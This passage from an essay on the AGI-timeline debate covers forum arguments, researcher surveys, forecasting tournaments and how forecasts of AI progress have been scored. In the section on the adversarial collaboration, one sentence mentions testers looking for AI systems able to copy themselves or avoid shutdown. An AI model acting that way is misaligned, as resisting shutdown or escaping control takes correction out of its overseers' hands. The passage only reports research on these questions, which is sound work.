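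Tone seems to have affected the votes too. Under the December post, Bouchard calmly explained to Mathers how financial analysts value AI companies and got +8. A much longer comment, which accused LessWrong of disabling its members' critical faculties and compared its influence to QAnon's, got +3. Mathers's reply to that comment disputed its history of the movement and got +16, despite being further down the thread. These scores, recorded on June 14, 2026, are small enough that two or three strong votes could change their order.

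### Who was being hostile

The most productive exchange under the April post concerned Moore's law, the trend of transistor counts on chips doubling about every two years. Bouchard had written that AI was not improving faster than that. Ben West replied that the best scores on ARC-AGI-2 had risen from 0.8% to 4% in about a year, which is more than two doublings, although he thought it rash to forecast from so few data points. Bouchard joked that someone who eats one sandwich today and two tomorrow is also beating Moore's law, then withdrew the comparison, calling it a mistake.

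The quarrel began over the same benchmark. Bouchard listed seven OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to o3-mini, each with a score of 0.0%. A commenter who was pushing for a global moratorium on AI development called this "somewhat disingenuous", because the current leaderboard listed two of them at 0.8% and 1.5%. Bouchard found the word "unnecessarily hostile" and said the figures came from the benchmark's launch announcement. When the commenter checked and reported that the announcement contained only two of the seven scores, Bouchard called this nitpicking.

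The commenter then quoted Bouchard's own post, which had described believers in near-term AGI as insular, intolerant of disagreement and given to saying "increasingly small numbers to each other", and called that paragraph hostile as well. Both had a point. The figures needed correcting, but a wrong list is not evidence of intent to deceive. Bouchard had also insulted a whole community before anyone in it replied. They still argued about facts, such as whether the most-cited AI scientists really had short timelines. Bouchard noted that Hinton and Bengio had both said 5 to 20 years, Bengio with 95% confidence and Hinton with only 50%.

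Long-timeline members can also be harsh with each other. In *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, Landau Taylor argued against trying to forecast AI at all. A LessWrong commenter whose own timelines were on the long side called that part one of the worst things they had heard from someone they respected a lot. Bouchard, however, singled out one opponent for praise, writing that talking to Mathers had made the other side's reasons easier to understand.

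### A critic of the METR graph

METR's graph of task length, which Karpathy disliked, measures each task by how long it takes a human expert. In 2025 the LessWrong post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* complained that people were using the graph to justify AGI before 2030. A simple extrapolation of the trend predicted that AI would complete month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. The author thought that inventing an important idea takes between a month and the length of a PhD, so he or she took the graph to suggest human-level AI between about 2030 and 2040.

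The later date, 2040, does not follow from the graph. METR's trend at the time was a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, going from a one-month task to a four-year PhD takes 5.6 doublings, or a little over three years, which gives 2034 at the latest. The trend would have to slow down to give 2040. The author did have reasons to doubt that it would continue, including the graph's small number of data points.

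The author mainly objected that the case for a speed-up was circular. Believers said AI would accelerate research by trying out improvements quickly, but that would help only if quick trial and error leads to AGI, which was the point in dispute. The author also argued that if AI was already helping programmers, the graph should already include the effect. A commenter replied that much AI research consists of tasks shorter than a month, so models could speed it up well before they could invent anything important. The commenter answered the circularity objection by pointing out that this kind of research had, in about five years, taken AI from machines that could not talk to machines that write programs.

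Members of the AI 2027 team also replied, explaining that they had nearly finished their scenario before the METR paper came out. The author admitted that focusing on them had been a mistake. One team member said that the graph had come as a slight relief, and that their own median had moved from 2027 to 2028, mostly for other reasons. The author also dropped a claim about the cost of running advanced models after a commenter objected, and regretted the combative tone.

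When asked what evidence would change their mind, the author mentioned METR's results holding up, which they did. In January 2026 METR (2026) published a note in which one of the paper's main authors put the growth at about sixfold in nine months, a doubling every three and a half months. The post's author added a line in 2026 saying "It looks like I was wrong!" The complaint about thin evidence has held up better. *How to game the METR plot*, a later LessWrong post, points out that the best models of 2025 were progressing through tasks of one to four hours, and that METR had only 14 tasks of that length. The author of the METR note also warns that people overstate the precision of the measurements.

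### Group pressure or better evidence

Sceptics on the forums give several explanations for why so many members expect AGI soon. One is that people who find the danger convincing are the most likely to join and stay. Bouchard noted that among AI experts or experienced forecasters, the median estimate is later, after 2045. But a commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that people with technical reasons to expect AGI soon may keep quiet for fear of helping somebody build it, so the public debate may contain too few of their arguments, though Taylor found this excuse suspicious.

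Another explanation is deference to respected members. Bouchard blamed Yudkowsky's authority. Mathers, who was in Oxford when effective altruism began there, thought the movement's interest in AI came more from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and recalled that the Oxford group had been much less certain about dates. Bouchard's own complaint that members had ignored a calculation by Ord, a widely respected co-founder of the movement, also fits this explanation poorly.

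Hearing the same estimates repeatedly is a subtler problem. The average of a hundred people's estimates can be accurate if their errors are independent, because the errors mostly cancel out. If they have all read the same essays, their errors go in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two people's errors, a hundred estimates are worth only about two independent ones, so a member who hears "2028" from everyone at a party may have learned much less than it seems. One reader of the METR post described short timelines as a state that people fall into and can't easily leave, partly because it is hard to stay calm while expecting to die in two years.

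Members' timelines lengthened in 2025, however, which should not have happened if they only talked each other into smaller numbers. The AI 2027 author's forecast had moved from 2027 to 2028, and Bouchard pointed out that the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus had moved from 2030 to 2033. People have also suspected pressure towards caution. Two well-known reports from the movement, on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe, gave moderate figures that their authors later revised in the alarming direction, as general opinion moved the same way. Some readers wondered whether the authors had held back at first to sound reasonable.

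Linch, another EA Forum member, rejected the search for social causes. He wrote that members thought AGI reasonably likely to come soon because that was correct "given the best available evidence", and that even without Yudkowsky or Bostrom, anyone who could read a graph would have noticed AI by 2025. He added that the best-supported view could still turn out wrong. Bouchard answered that the two kinds of explanation are compatible, since someone can believe in evolution both because it is true and because they took a biology class. This is right, but it means that showing where a belief came from does not refute it.

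Events have favoured the members with short timelines. Six years after Taylor's post, one participant returned to say that she had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, and that the people promoting AI in 2019 had been right about the direction, whatever their motives. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), by a METR employee, reports that forecasts made in January 2026 about AI's programming ability looked much too conservative within weeks. *Updating my AI timelines* explains why a LessWrong member who had become known for long timelines, and had offered to bet on them, shortened his. This does not prove that members reasoned well in 2019 or 2025, since a group can be right for bad reasons. But there is less need to explain their views by group pressure, because a person could have reached the same view by following the technology.

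No systematic study seems to have measured how people on X, Reddit, LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum receive long-timeline claims. The last two would be the easiest places to do one, because they keep dates, scores and replies. A researcher could collect every post that gives a timeline and have readers rate its tone and the quality of its argument without seeing its score. The researcher could then check whether sceptical posts get less karma, or fewer replies that address their argument, than equally polite and careful posts predicting AGI by 2030. The study would also have to allow for the author's reputation and for posts that members deleted or were afraid to write.

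## Surveys, structured debates and scored forecasts

Yarrow Bouchard defended long timelines on the EA Forum partly by arguing that most AI researchers also doubted that AGI was close. If that is right, LeCun and Marcus disagree with a few companies rather than with their profession. Several large surveys bear on this, but their results depend heavily on the wording of the question and on who replied.

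### Who holds the minority view

The most quoted figure comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society that surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. When it asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The Decoder covered the result at the time in *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The question was about method and included no date, so someone who expected a breakthrough the following year could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2030.

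The AAAI (2025) survey received 475 responses, 67% of them from people who worked mainly in academia and 19% from corporate researchers. About a fifth were from students. The report's introduction does not give the number of people invited, so the response rate cannot be calculated from it. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and about 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems with bodies). If the AGI questions attracted a similar share, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people.

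The same survey suggests that more people shared Marcus's view than the jokes about him implied. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought symbolic methods would have to supply at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning. Many of these respondents probably worked on such methods, since 79% called the topic relevant to their research. But they were also experts, and their view was close to the one LeCun had called worthless in 2018.

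AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers about AI timelines since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of its 2023 survey, which contacted people who had published at six leading conferences and journals. The group offered each person $50 to respond and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

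Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. This is nearly the same event as high-level machine intelligence, but the combined forecast was 2116. Answers also varied with the question format. Half of the participants gave the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the others gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. Forecasts gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within 17 years in the first format and within 34 years in the second. A person could therefore accurately cite this survey for AGI in 2040 or in the next century.

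AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 2,052 people responded to 19,874 invitations, a rate of 10%, and the analysis covered 1,580 of the respondents. The date for all tasks had moved to 2042 and the date for all occupations to 2098.

The best recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The panel includes scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in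 every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panel members gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. They then gave the year they expected that agreement, assuming it came. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates assume that agreement comes this century, so they leave out the 20% chance that it does not. The overall probability reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional probability is 62.5% (0.5/0.8).

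| Survey | Asked | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | machines better and cheaper at every task | even odds by 2047 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | machines better and cheaper at every occupation | even odds by 2116 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | every task | even odds by 2042 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | every occupation | even odds by 2098 |
| Expert panel, experts | April–May 2026 | most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
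| Expert panel, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | the same | 2047, if it happens by 2100 |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 66% say it exists or is at most five years away |

The last row comes from an online survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The survey is small and its definition of AGI is easier to meet than the panel's, so it can't show that opinion shifted by decades in five months. It does show that some respondents treated how AGI will be built and when it will arrive as separate questions. 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and since 66% and 52.4% add up to more than 100%, at least 18% must have given both answers.

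Asking people to predict what a panel will decide can also cause confusion. After its panel's first results came out in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts saw a 23% chance of a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked them to predict their fellow panellists' judgement. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" thinks that most of the panel will not, which is very different from seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress. A forum critic pointed this out, and comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thank the institute for correcting both its report and its post, a small but clear case of engagement on the merits.

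### How a majority becomes a minority at work

Long timelines are common in most of these surveys. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarized the panel's early results and contrasted the experts' later dates with those of company leaders, who expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. The leaders were outliers, but they decided what to build and whom to hire.

Differences in who takes jobs at frontier labs can give the labs a different balance of opinion from the wider field, even if they punish no one for dissent. In a hypothetical field of 10,000 researchers, 7,000 doubt that AGI is near and 3,000 expect it soon. If 4% of the doubters and 20% of the others join frontier labs, the labs employ 280 doubters and 600 believers. Doubters are then 70% of the field but only 32% of the labs' staff. A doubter at a lab could be outnumbered at work but agree with most people at a conference.

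The surveys probably miss many people who believe in short timelines. The researchers who ran the December 2024 survey think it under-represents people at frontier labs, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names. This matters for interpreting the averages, since lab employees can see models that nobody else can. But they also own shares in the companies and hear the same forecasts from their colleagues, so it isn't clear how much extra weight their views deserve. Grace and colleagues warn that even academic researchers are experts in AI, not forecasting.

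Few respondents to the 2023 survey saw themselves as dissenters from the field. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist, only 10% said "a lot". Most of the others almost certainly underestimated their disagreement, because the forecasts varied so widely.

### Organized argument

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice organized long debates between people who disagree about AI. Both were mainly about the risk of catastrophe from AI or other threats, not about when AGI will arrive. They are still relevant here because the participants had the time, attention and invitations that dissenters often say they lack.

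From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament made predictions about nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and AI. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with bonuses for reasoning that persuaded others. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few of them changed their minds. The median domain expert estimated a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster estimated 1%, and the two groups disagreed most about AI.

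The tournament was an imperfect test of argument, though. One participant recalled that their team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts also had closer ties to effective altruism, as 42% of them had attended a meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters.

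The institute's second attempt, in April and May 2023, was much more intensive. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the concerned group. For eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote to each other and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on these activities, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

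The institute asked them to look for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. In its example of a fairly good crux, someone who sees a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe identifies an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the person's estimate of the risk falls to 6.2%, and otherwise it rises to 29.7%. The weighted average should still be 25%, and it is, because people who already knew which way the answer would change their estimate should have changed it beforehand.

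According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to some of the reductions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public began giving AI risk after GPT-4. One of the best cruxes the groups found was whether testers would find an AI system with dangerous abilities, such as copying itself or avoiding shutdown. The groups expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

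The two sides could summarize each other's arguments well, both during the project and afterwards, which suggests they had not talked past each other. Their forecasts for powerful AI were also surprisingly close. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed widely about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

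The Forecasting Research Institute traced much of the disagreement to broader assumptions. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. Twenty-two people are too few to generalize from, and choosing one side through a funder's recommendations was odd. But the project shows that people can hear an argument in full and understand it without being persuaded. If a lab keeps its timeline after hearing from LeCun, that alone is not evidence that it refused to listen.

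### Scoring one forecast

Some of the tournament's predictions can now be scored, including those about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% probability and domain experts 8.6%.

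A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The superforecasters gave a probability of 0.023 to an event that happened, so their score is (1 − 0.023)², or 0.955.

| Forecast | Probability of gold | Score, given that it happened | Score if it had not happened |
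|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both groups did much worse than a coin toss, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts. An event with a 2.3% probability should happen about once in 43 times, so a single miss does not prove that the forecast was unreasonable. But the forecast looks worse alongside the other AI questions, where superforecasters gave the scores that AI reached a probability of 9.3% on a mathematics benchmark, 7.2% on general knowledge and 20.1% on reading. If the four results were independent, the chance of all of them would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. They are not independent, because faster AI progress raises every score at once, so the superforecasters' errors were closer to one large mistake about the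 speed of AI progress than to four separate ones.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions settled so far. Experts were too hopeful about green technology. For instance, they expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risks by 2100, so the results can't show which side was right in the larger argument.

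### Who was right about the past 18 months

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, compared a wider range of predictions with what had happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

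Todd had a stake in the result, because he had published an article in March 2025 arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. However, he included his own mistakes, several of them large. The table also shows other people's predictions, taken from his review. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematical problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming problems.

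| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
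| A famous unsolved problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row is the most striking. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. In December 2024, they put the date at about 2054. Less than two years later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

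He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell in early 2025 whether that would last, so his forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. On the curve that these scores tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, though it looks much smaller.

The expert panel made a similar mistake as late as the spring of 2026. METR measures the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than its usual 50%. The experts' median forecast for this measure at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. This mistake is a reason to treat the panel's AGI date of around 2050 with some caution, though the panel's definition of AGI covers many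 kinds of work that software tasks don't test.

Todd's verdict on company leaders needs more caution. He suggests that people would have forecast well if they had expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months. Tripling a six-month forecast adds only a year, but tripling a longer one adds far more. Amodei's forecast of October 2025 ran to the end of 2027, 26 months away. Tripling that gives six and a half years, or spring 2032, which would be nearer to Karpathy's decade than to Amodei's date. The scores also come mostly from benchmarks and revenue, and nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of AGI itself.

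Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption, but not the prediction that the models themselves would stall.

### Cotra and Kokotajlo revise

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, found in March 2026 that her January forecasts were already too low. When she made them, the best model could complete software tasks of about five hours half the time. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gave a range from 15 hours (20th percentile) to 40 hours (80th percentile).

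A new model reached an estimated time horizon of 12 hours in February. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take that number literally because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She relied more on the model's results on long tasks. It solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, at least some of the time. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess for the end of the year was a time horizon of over 100 hours.

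Going from five hours to 24 takes about 2.3 doublings, and going to 100 takes 4.3, so Cotra had nearly doubled her estimate of the year's progress within two months. At METR's recent rate of one doubling every three and a half months, 12 hours in February becomes about 87 in December, much closer to her second guess than her first. METR may not have tasks long enough to measure that. Cotra doubted her colleagues could write new ones fast enough, and wondered whether the measure would still mean much for projects that several agents can divide between them.

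Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, has revised his dates in both directions. His median forecast had slipped to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. In November 2025 he said that things were going somewhat slower than the scenario described and that he now told people "around 2030". During 2026, as progress sped up, he and his colleagues moved their dates earlier.

The title of *AI 2027* made these changes look more embarrassing than they were. The scenario described the year its authors considered most likely, but their medians were later. A forecaster who thinks AGI could take decades will have a median well after the most likely year, because the median also takes the later years into account. Todd cites an estimate from Kokotajlo's team that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. If that pace held, the superintelligence that the scenario places at the end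 of 2027 would arrive between the spring of 2028 and early 2029. The scenario also underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Bouchard had predicted that believers would keep postponing their dates. Kokotajlo postponed his when progress looked slower, but he also moved them earlier when it looked faster. A forecaster who follows the evidence should revise in both directions, though this doesn't guarantee that Kokotajlo's current forecast is right.

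### Responsible scepticism

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (November 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams tries to work out what a sceptic could still reasonably say. He first sets out what he calls the superintelligence perspective, the view that AI will do most AI research within a few years, progress will then speed up dramatically, and the resulting systems will far surpass the best humans and transform the world very soon after they arrive.

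Williams leans against this, but he distinguishes his scepticism from the kind that dismisses chatbots as fancy autocomplete or predicts that deep learning is about to hit a wall. For him, a responsible sceptic accepts that capabilities are improving fast and doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could reproduce. He counts Narayanan and Steven Pinker, Marcus's old teacher, among the people who meet this standard. He links to Marcus's 2022 essay as an example of the other kind of scepticism, which fairly clearly implies that he thinks Marcus doesn't meet it.

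He first argues that very large and sudden changes are rare, so the superintelligence perspective, which predicts the largest and fastest in history, needs unusually strong evidence. This principle is sound, but it gives only a starting point. Suppose a sceptic starts at 1% and then meets evidence that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, which is a probability of about 17%. The sceptic should still think the claim is probably false, but could no longer treat it as absurd.

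How much the evidence should change someone's mind depends on which part of the perspective they doubt. The proofs of 2026, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis days before Williams wrote, are strong evidence that AI can do original intellectual work. They are much weaker evidence that hospitals and factories will change within a year or two of superintelligence, because those changes could take longer however good AI becomes at mathematics. Similarly, the superforecasters' belief that the world changes slowly led them to forecast badly on the Olympiad question but well on the economy.

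Williams, himself a sceptic, knows of no decisive argument against the superintelligence perspective, so he thinks responsible sceptics have to allow that it may be right and that this possibility should weigh heavily in public decisions. He also thinks the best sceptical arguments dispute only the speed and scale of change, not its direction. They could show that AI will improve itself more slowly than enthusiasts expect, or that its effects will be more gradual. This describes Erdil's forecast of 2045 quite well but fits LeCun less well, since he thinks the industry is using the wrong method, even though he too expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually.

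### Being right and deserving an answer

These scores don't measure whether anyone treated the forecasters fairly. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. That phrase contains no argument, so it would have been dismissive even if the forecast had turned out to be wrong.

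The superforecasters, by contrast, gave probabilities and wrote down reasons that others could examine, even though they badly underestimated AI progress. Someone who disagreed with them in 2022 should have responded to those reasons.

A practical way to keep the two questions apart is to read a reply as if the prediction had turned out the other way. If the reply still addresses the claim, it was a real answer. This test has to rely on what people knew at the time, since a critic of Dettmers in December 2025 can't be expected to cite the models of 2026.

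Past accuracy does affect how much attention a forecaster deserves. Someone who has missed four forecasts in the same direction should expect others to ask what has changed before they consider a fifth. But past scores are a poor reason to ignore a new argument, particularly when the earlier questions were about benchmarks and the new one is about hospitals. The tournament's next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.
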